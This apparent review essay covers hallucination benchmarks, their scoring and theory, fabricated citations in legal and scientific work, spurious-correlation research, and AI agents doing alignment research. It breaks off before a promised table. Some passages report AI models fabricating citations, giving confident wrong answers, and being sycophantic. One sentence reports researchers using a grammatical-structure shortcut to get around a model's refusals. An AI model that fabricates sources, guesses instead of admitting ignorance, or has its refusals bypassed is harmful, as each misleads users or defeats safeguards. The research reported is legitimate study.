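The new test was AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). For example, models must give the heating value of a ton of coal coke to one decimal place. They cannot search the web, and they are told that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer.

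A grading model marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The company then calculates three figures:

accuracy = right answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The net score runs from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining a question. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at the launch in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8.

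By early December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score, 67, and answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. That October, Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so comparing 4.8 with 67 probably understates the improvement. There is little sign that developers trained on the 10 percent of questions that are public, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

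If Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and its net score was 67, it answered about 12 percent incorrectly. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about 57 percent of the questions it didn't get right, and to more than half of them even after allowing for rounding.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.2 percent, was the lowest among models that answered at least 45 percent of questions correctly. Its accuracy cannot have been much above 66 percent, because that would have put its net score in the top three, and versions of Fable 5.2 held all three places.

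The table compares these models with three from the launch. The other columns determine the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Tested | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |
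| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 45–66% | 1–2% | 4% | 43–64 |

When Fable 5.2 gives an answer, it is wrong about 13 percent of the time, compared with 2 to 5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures are different from the hallucination rate, which people easily misread as the share of a model's answers that are false.

### More knowledge or more abstention

A model can raise its net score by answering more questions correctly or by declining more of the questions it would get wrong. Anthropic's gain came from more correct answers. If Claude 4.1 Opus had answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and kept its hallucination rate of 48 percent, its net score would have been 69, slightly above Fable 5.2's score. With its original share of correct answers and a hallucination rate of 4 percent, it would have scored about 33.

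Google's models changed mostly in the other way. At the launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported a hallucination rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which implies a rate of roughly 80 percent or higher. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4 percent.

A model can have a high hallucination rate without guessing recklessly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 87 percent sure of its answer to each of 91 questions, and declines nine others because it has no idea of the answers. It will get about 79 right and 12 wrong, and its hallucination rate will be 57 percent, the same as Fable 5.2's. Each decision to answer was reasonable, because under the test's scoring an answer is worth giving whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. To reach 4 percent, a model has to decline many questions it would probably have answered correctly,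 or be unusually good at telling which of its answers are wrong.

Much of the extra knowledge probably comes from general progress. Jackson and colleagues found that, among open models, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nor did models that scored well on a range of other tests. In late 2026 a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, had one of the three lowest rates, 8 percent. OpenAI explains that this can happen because a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little knowledge has to estimate whether it is enough to answer.

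There is better evidence that dedicated work increased abstention. OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model answered no more of these questions correctly than the older one, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers. Its hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula was 33 percent, compared with 99 percent for the older model.

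*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) shows how simple such training can be. Training on factual questions usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The researchers also gave 1 when the model said it was unsure. After this training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had rarely abstained, did so on 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and 27.5 percent of those in GPQA, a test of advanced science. It could have earned full marks by abstaining on every question, but it kept answering when it was confident. The researchers attribute this to the smaller change in behaviour it required.

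Google may have used a similar method for Gemini 4 Carbon, but its score alone is not enough to establish that. The low rates of some models are therefore good evidence that a developer can greatly reduce false recall by training a model to abstain, but they are not much help in estimating how many researchers that took.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, tried to explain why hallucination had persisted despite extensive research. The first part of their argument is about pretraining and holds even if the training text contains no errors.

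They start with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can be used for this by accepting each statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Suppose that there are 1,000 plausible false statements and that the threshold is one in a thousand. If the model accepts 200 of them, each has a probability above 0.1 percent, so together they make up more than 20 percent of what the model generates. On a test that is half true statements and half false ones, the same 200 mistakes produce an error rate of 10 percent. The model therefore generates falsehoods at least twice as often as it makes this kind of mistake on the test. The full result is

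share of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate at judging validity) − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − δ

The second term is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one form of miscalibration. Pretraining tends to keep δ small for the same reason that base models are usually well calibrated. A base model could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict text very badly.

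Birthdays are hard for a model because no pattern connects them to names, so it has to memorise each one. Models seldom get Einstein's wrong, because it appears so often in the training data. For facts with no such pattern, the share that appear exactly once in the training data is an approximate minimum for the error rate. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of them wrong. The estimate comes from Alan Turing's method for working out how much a sample has missed. When many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear at all.

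Other false statements come from weaknesses that better models can overcome. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and reliably counted one. A general improvement removed this particular error, as we would expect if general progress solves specific problems.

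The theory does not imply that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. Hallucination would then count as solved with a guarantee, but few people would want to use the system.

### Why grading rewards guessing

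The second part of the argument concerns post-training, which could teach a model to admit ignorance but often has not. Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks score answers. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions reliably and have a 25 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If each correct answer earns a point, a model that guesses on the other 40 scores about 70, and one that answers "I don't know" to them scores 60. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the guessing model scores about 40 and the other still scores 60.

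Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, then

expected score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 50% (lose 1) | *t* = 75% (lose 3) | *t* = 90% (lose 9) |
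|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper gives the penalty for a 75 percent threshold as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit for it, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) later found that four other widely used benchmarks also gave no credit for abstaining.

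Kalai and colleagues concluded that one more hallucination test would make little difference as long as hundreds of ordinary benchmarks rewarded guessing, so they wanted to change how the main benchmarks are scored. If they are right, the number of people studying hallucination matters less than the scoring rules that everyone else uses. Habryka makes a similar complaint about researchers who chase the wrong measure.

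### Objections and later tests

Developers faced the same benchmarks, but their models hallucinated at very different rates. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026), a blog post, quoted AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 48 percent for Claude Fable 5, 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28 percent for GLM-5.2. If scoring rules determined how often models guessed, these rates should have been closer together. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than its predecessor on SimpleQA.

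Gemini 4 Carbon then reached 4 percent without any general reform of the benchmarks, which seems to contradict the claim that only such a reform could deal with the problem. But Artificial Analysis publishes a prominent ranking that deducts a point for each wrong answer, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted. If this ranking led Google to train the model to abstain, they were right about incentives but overestimated how many tests had to change.

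*Innovation* (2026) criticizes the theory of pretraining on different grounds, pointing out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, does not define truth separately from the training text. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead divides statements into valid ones and errors, which comes closer to what people mean by hallucination, but it still assumes that someone can tell the two apart.

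It is also unclear whether models respond sensibly when the instructions state a penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested this by telling models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, asking for an answer with a confidence level, and letting them abstain. The models scored lower than they would have by following their own stated confidence, so a model can express doubt and still answer when it should abstain.

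But models do make some use of their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 questions, then asked the same questions again with the option to abstain. It then estimated the confidence level at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. The analysis adjusted for the difficulty of each question, because otherwise the model might have seemed to be using its confidence when it was only recognising hard questions.

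Training can make the threshold adjustable. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that some earlier methods trained a separate model for each penalty. Its method trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the user sets, with little loss of general ability. The same model would suit both a doctor who wants only answers that are very likely to be right and a quiz player who wants a guess every time.

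Kalai and colleagues also argue that web search reduces hallucination but will not eliminate it, because a model whose developers rewarded guessing will still guess when a search finds nothing useful.

### Hallucinations about supplied documents

AA-Omniscience tests only recall. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark tests whether an AI agent can do legal work from documents it receives, using 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, three judges grade each piece of work, and the latest edition also checks it against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

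This rule is harsher than the penalty in AA-Omniscience, because one invented fact can cancel otherwise perfect work. It suits legal work, where a client may rely on the whole document. The overall score is a poor measure of hallucination, though, since an agent can also fail by overlooking a clause or misunderstanding the law. An agent that leaves out a doubtful point may avoid a hallucination but miss a requirement, so the benchmark rewards abstaining less than AA-Omniscience does.

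### Invented citations in courts and journals

Chatbots invent citations much less often than they used to. In a 2023 study, 55 percent of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same requests to recent models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a source, though some other models still did.

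Queen and Zou retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. The findings on fabricated citations and letter-counting mistakes had expired. Those on hallucinations in specialised subjects and invented names for software packages had only weakened. This fits the theory that rare facts are the hardest for models to get right, because training data contains little about them.

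The number of invented citations found in real documents has nonetheless risen sharply. According to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

These figures could have risen even if chatbots got better. If models invented citations a fifth as often but lawyers used the models 40 times as much, the number of bad filings would rise eightfold. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake cases, and some lawyers probably use older or cheaper models. The tracker cannot separate these causes, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and how many fake citations went unnoticed.

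At least one estimate of fabricated references in science includes the total number of papers and citations. Fortune (2026) reported in May on an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers with 97 million citations. The auditors found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 papers, or about one reference in 24,000 and one paper in 830. The lead researcher, who develops AI for healthcare at Columbia University, began the audit after an AI tool inserted a fabricated source into his work.

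*The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* analysis by Naddaf and Quill, reported a much larger number, finding that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI. The two investigations covered different publications, and it is hard to tell an invented reference from a badly garbled one, since authors made mistakes in their references long before chatbots existed.

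AI researchers have had the same trouble. Fortune (2026) reported in January that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had found 50 hallucinated citations in papers under review for ICLR. GPTZero then found others in papers that NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, had accepted. ICLR hired the company to check future submissions.

The best models now seldom invent citations, but lawyers, journals and conferences still have to plan for invented ones, so the problem remains unsolved by the standard of ordinary use.

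## Spurious correlations: many methods and strong simple baselines

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods to stop models from relying on spurious correlations, such as the one between cows and grass in photos. In several careful comparisons, the methods did little better than ordinary training with good settings or a simple change to the data.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a test of the problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and the ocean. A model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95 percent of waterbirds are on water and 95 percent of landbirds on land.

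The table shows how two imaginary models would do. One uses only the background, and the other uses only the bird and is right 90 percent of the time.

| Group | Training images | Share | Background-only model | Bird-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 90% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 90% |
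| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 90% |
| Average | | | 95% | 90% |
| Worst group | | | 0% | 90% |

The model that ignores the bird has the higher average. Sagawa and colleagues therefore reported *worst-group accuracy* as well, which is the model's accuracy in the group where it does worst:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups *g* of accuracy_g

When trained in the ordinary way, ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged 97.3 percent accuracy on new images with the same mix of groups, but only 60.0 percent in the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land.

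### Which feature is the right one

If every waterbird in the training data were on water and every landbird on land, the bird and the background would predict the label equally well. Nothing in the images would show which one the developer intended the model to use. Someone who wanted to sort photographs by habitat could use the same images and labels, and would consider the bird the spurious feature.

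The few exceptions in Waterbirds show that the background is an imperfect clue, but not that a model should ignore it. Real ducks are usually near water, so an app for birdwatchers might make fewer mistakes if it used the background.

In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) argue that whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the developer wants from the model. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Of the 287 machine learning papers they reviewed, only 12 used a causal definition. The most common view, in 126 papers, was that models should use correlations that hold in new data, but researchers rarely said which new data.

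One example is a 2018 study of a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position differed between hospitals, and the token helped to predict disease in the data from those hospitals. A developer needs information from outside the data to know that the network shouldn't use the token.

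### Group DRO and Just Train Twice

The method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), gets this information from people, who label the group of every training image. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so the 56 waterbirds on land have little influence. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of the worst group:

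minimise over θ: maximum over groups *g* of [ average of *L*(*f*_θ(*x*), *y*) over the images in *g* ]

The software keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high.

At first this helped only a little. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9 percent on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1 percent on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is the label and gender is the spurious feature. A large network can fit all its training images perfectly, which leaves almost no loss to reduce in any group. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent this, for example by penalising large parameter values or stopping training early.

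With these changes and careful tuning, Group DRO reached 91.4 percent on Waterbirds and 88.9 percent on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0 to 93.5 percent, a smaller drop than adversarial training usually causes. In the same comparison, a much older technique, showing the network images from each group equally often, reached 88.0 percent on Waterbirds.

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids this by training one model briefly and assuming that its mistakes are mostly examples where the shortcut fails. It then trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. The method reached 86.7 percent on Waterbirds. It still needs group labels for a smaller *validation set*, the examples researchers set aside to choose settings such as the length of training.

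### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that ordinary networks had learned more about the birds than their scores suggested. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds in the usual way had 73.8 percent accuracy in the worst group. Replacing the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey raised this to 93.7 percent. A network trained on grey backgrounds did only slightly better, at 95.5 percent.

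The network could therefore recognise the birds but was giving the background too much weight. Its last layer sets these weights when it combines the features that earlier layers have detected into a final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9 percent, slightly higher than with Group DRO, with much less computation.

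The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it trained on validation images that Group DRO used only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues answered this kind of objection by saying that anyone who has group-labelled images should use them to improve the model.

### DomainBed

Two earlier studies had raised doubts about how much specialised methods add. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied a closely related task in which a model trains on several kinds of data and must then work on a kind it has never seen. For example, it might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches.

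"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" introduced DomainBed, software that runs every algorithm under the same conditions. The paper compared ordinary training with eight specialised algorithms, including Group DRO, on seven image datasets. It tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm in each test and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy, and the specialised algorithms ranged from 65.5 to 67.2 percent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried two other ways of choosing the settings, and no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under either one.

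Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the collections, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They thought this was probably due to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as cropping and recolouring. Researchers can easily credit a new algorithm with gains that came from a better network, as they did in metric learning.

One result was more favourable to specialised work. In Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label, but the link changes from one part of the data to another. Invariant risk minimisation is an algorithm that looks for features whose link with the label stays the same. It scored 70.2 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for ordinary training, but only when the researchers chose its settings using data like the test data. When they used only data like the training data, it scored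 51.8 percent and ordinary training scored 52.0 percent. The algorithm could help, but a developer without examples of the new conditions would not have known how to set it up.

### Balancing the data

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried an even simpler approach. They randomly discarded training examples until every group was the size of the smallest, then trained as usual. On Waterbirds, this left 224 of the 4,795 training images.

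They compared this with other methods on four benchmarks, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method and running each combination five times. The benchmarks were Waterbirds, CelebA and two collections of text. In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, a model must detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

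| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Balancing by discarding examples | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Balancing did about as well as Group DRO on three of the four benchmarks and trained about seven times faster. Idrissi and colleagues asked whether benchmarks that a model can nearly solve with so little data represent a real problem. Group DRO was clearly better on MultiNLI, where balancing leaves only about 9,000 of 206,000 sentence pairs. The researchers suspected that the shortcut in MultiNLI is too mild to justify losing so much data.

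The score for ordinary training is just as important. On Waterbirds, ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 percent in the first experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, 74.9 percent in a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, and 85.5 percent here. A new method that scored 86 percent would appear to gain 26 points over the first of these baselines but only half a point over the last.

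However, Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings for every method, including "ordinary" training, by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, ordinary training lost 15.6 points of worst-group accuracy on average across the four benchmarks, and the other methods lost between 10 and 24. Having group labels when choosing settings often mattered more than which method they used.

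In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a partial way around this. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and found that choosing settings by accuracy on the worst class (for example, all waterbirds, whatever the background) worked surprisingly well without any group labels. The algorithms helped with some kinds of shift between groups but not others.

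### Special methods or better pretrained models

The networks in these studies were trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, so some of their ability to recognise birds came from general work on vision. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tried to separate this contribution from that of specialised methods.

The researchers first trained some networks in the ordinary way and others with Group DRO or one of two ways of reweighting the data. They then retrained each network's last layer on balanced data. After that, the specialised methods were never more than one or two points ahead of ordinary training on any of six datasets. On Waterbirds, ordinary training was slightly ahead of Group DRO, with 91.1 percent against 90.0. Group DRO had mostly been improving the last layer, which can be retrained directly with much less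 compute.

The choice of pretrained network made a larger difference. The table compares ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Ordinary training | With the last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 88.9% | 97.2% |

Using the better network removed about two-thirds of the errors in the worst group, and retraining the last layer removed slightly more. Dedicated work and general progress therefore contributed about equally on this benchmark, although the useful part of the dedicated work was very simple.

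Better networks were not enough on CelebA, where Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models. Without retraining the last layer, none got more than 51 percent accuracy in the worst group. With retraining, the best got 92.2 percent. A more capable network is better at detecting hair colour, but it is also good at detecting gender, and ordinary training does little to make it rely on one rather than the other.

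The high scores on Waterbirds are also less impressive because the larger version of ImageNet, which is used for pretraining, includes many of the same kinds of bird. One ConvNeXt network scored 94 percent with only its last layer trained on Waterbirds images. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use Waterbirds as their main measure of how well a method learns features.

Newer work combines the two approaches. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) adds a training stage to CLIP and SigLIP2, general models trained to match images with text. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 90 percent even when every training image had the matching background. Retraining the last layer fails in that case because the training images include no exceptions to learn from.

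### Benchmarks that disagree

A method that works on Waterbirds may not work elsewhere. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published scores for 22 methods. Retraining the last layer ranked best on Waterbirds but second worst on NICO++, another image dataset with varied backgrounds.

They then measured how much of each benchmark's difficulty came from the spurious correlation. They compared a model trained normally with one trained to give small groups more weight, looking at how well each explained the worst group's labels. The second model did much better on Waterbirds and CelebA, but worse on NICO++. NICO++ is therefore hard mainly for other reasons, which weakens it as evidence against retraining the last layer. ImageNetBG, one of the eight existing benchmarks they examined, barely had a worst group.

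Bell and colleagues advised developers to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own data. The advice is sensible, but they can measure that similarity only after identifying the spurious feature.

### Shortcuts in vision-language and language models

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether training on very varied data stops general models such as GPT-4o from relying on shortcuts. It studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers collected questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and used people, models and altered images to find the errors caused by spurious correlations. They identified 124 types and added ten artificial examples of each to the real one.

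The best of 15 models answered 37.1 percent of these questions correctly. The test exaggerates how often models fail, because it started from one model's mistakes, but it shows that large and varied training data had not removed these shortcuts. Fine-tuning on the artificial examples raised accuracy to 78.4 percent. The researchers concluded that models can learn to avoid shortcuts, including ones they were not trained to avoid.

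*MVI-Bench* (2025), a test that pairs ordinary images with misleading ones, found that shortcuts are still hard to remove when the training data gives the right answers but no reasons for them.

Language models also learn shortcuts, and *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that they link a sentence's grammatical structure with its topic. For example, if most training questions with a certain structure are about geography, a model may treat a new question with that structure as geography even when the words make no sense. The researchers also used this weakness to get around a model's refusals. They could not confirm the cause in GPT-4o because its training data is secret, and they did not test models that reason step by step.

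These shortcuts can also cause hallucinations. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of misleading associations in training data and found that they led models to give false answers confidently and consistently. Methods that detect hallucinations by looking for low confidence or inconsistent answers missed these errors, and larger models still made them.

All four papers date from 2025, and the leading models have improved a great deal since then, so today's models would probably score higher. The reported scores are still good evidence that the problem persisted for at least three years after the near-perfect results on Waterbirds.

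### How much research there is

Bell and Wang searched for papers that mentioned spurious correlations, spurious features or shortcuts, and that had at least one citation and a free copy online. They found 713. After removing irrelevant and low-quality papers and adding 16 from reference lists, they had 287.

Even this count depends on who did the screening. Bell and Wang kept 49 of the first 200 papers (25 percent), which they had picked at random, but 222 of the other 513 (43 percent), which they screened with an assistant. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The first rate would give about 175 papers if applied to all 713, and the second about 310.

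The true total is higher, because researchers also use other names for the problem. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues, lists "group robustness" and "dataset biases" among them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reviewed a hundred papers on domain generalisation by 2020. A reasonable guess is between several hundred and two thousand papers, far fewer than the roughly 16,500 on adversarial examples.

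### Known and unknown shortcuts

The Waterbirds benchmark is close to solved. The error rate in the worst group fell from 40 percent in 2019 to about 3 percent in 2022. Much of the improvement came from three papers with three or four authors each, with help from pretrained networks that other people had built.

Researchers have kept using Waterbirds anyway. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), *SAGE* (2026) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) all tested new methods on it between July and October 2026. The first still used ResNet-50. An older network makes it easier to compare a method with previous ones, but also leaves room for gains that a better network had made unnecessary four years earlier.

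The general problem remains unsolved in practice. A developer who knows about a shortcut and can collect balanced examples now has simple ways to reduce a model's reliance on it. But nobody would have labelled X-rays by the position of a metal token before discovering that the network was using it. No method can guarantee protection against all spurious correlations either, because, as Bell and Wang point out, no model can work on every possible kind of data.

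Nobody could have inferred from the number of papers that the benchmark was nearly finished or that the wider problem was still open. Many of the papers propose training methods for known shortcuts, and the comparisons found little difference between such methods. Extra researchers might be more useful for finding new shortcuts, since groups can work independently, one on X-rays and another on legal documents.

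## AI agents as researchers: what happens when effort can be bought

A laboratory can test whether adding AI agents makes a problem more likely to be solved, by giving the same problem to five copies of a model or fifty and deciding how long they work. A similar test with human researchers would require rerunning the history of machine learning with, say, half as many people, which is impossible. Agents also leave a record of everything they try, including their failures.

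### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included sycophancy, vulnerability to jailbreaks, making claims that a supplied document does not support, and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance.

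For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Separate software scored the result, and the agent posted it on a forum where the other four could read it and build on it. On each benchmark, the score was

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

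Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which counted as zero if any benchmark score failed to improve. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and the software disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

Scores rose over time for all ten faults. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But the faults did not disappear. In the sycophancy runs that tested which parts of the set-up mattered, the full set-up closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap.

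For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, as much as one researcher for about six and a half hours.

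Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not see how their ideas performed and revise them. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If the scores differed only by chance, the best would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The results on unseen benchmarks are good evidence that the improvements were real, but not of how people would have done with 150 tries. The safer conclusion is that many cheap attempts can beat a few careful ones when software can score each attempt.

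The agents did not succeed by trying a wide variety of methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that already dominated the literature. Across the ten faults, groups that explored more widely did not score higher. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty where the agents chose their own direction.

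Sharing results may have mattered more. The agents closed 23 percent of the gap on sycophancy with the forum and 17 percent without it, although each figure comes from a single run. Karl and colleagues complained that human researchers rarely have such a forum for methods that failed.

### Whether extra effort raises the score

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, found almost no link between effort and success. They turned 1,000 published AI papers into tasks and tested models from seven companies on ten of them. The agents beat the paper's reproduced method in 84 percent of attempts when they could start from it, and in 74 percent when they had to design their own. Chip time and the number of turns (rounds of work by the agent) each explained at most 2 percent of the variation in scores. Within tasks, the rank correlation between effort and score stayed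 between -0.22 and 0.22.

However, the agents decided when to stop, within the same limits of 200 turns and 30 hours of chip time for every attempt. If students can leave an exam whenever they like, the time they spend may not correlate with their marks, yet most of them would do worse if the exam were cut to ten minutes. The result shows that effort is a poor guide to which attempts went well, but not what the same agent would have achieved if the limits had been doubled.

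Lu, Konan and Liu argue that research quality explains the scores, because a language model's ratings of each attempt closely matched its score. But one of the five qualities the model rated was how far the method had moved the metric, which is nearly the same thing as the score.

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) set the budget themselves in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, which compares two ways of organising an agent's work. AutoResearch changes a program, tests it, keeps the change if the score improves, and continues from there. PrimeScientist spreads its effort across several plans at first, then concentrates on the best ones as the budget runs out. The table shows the reward on three programming tasks at four budgets, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

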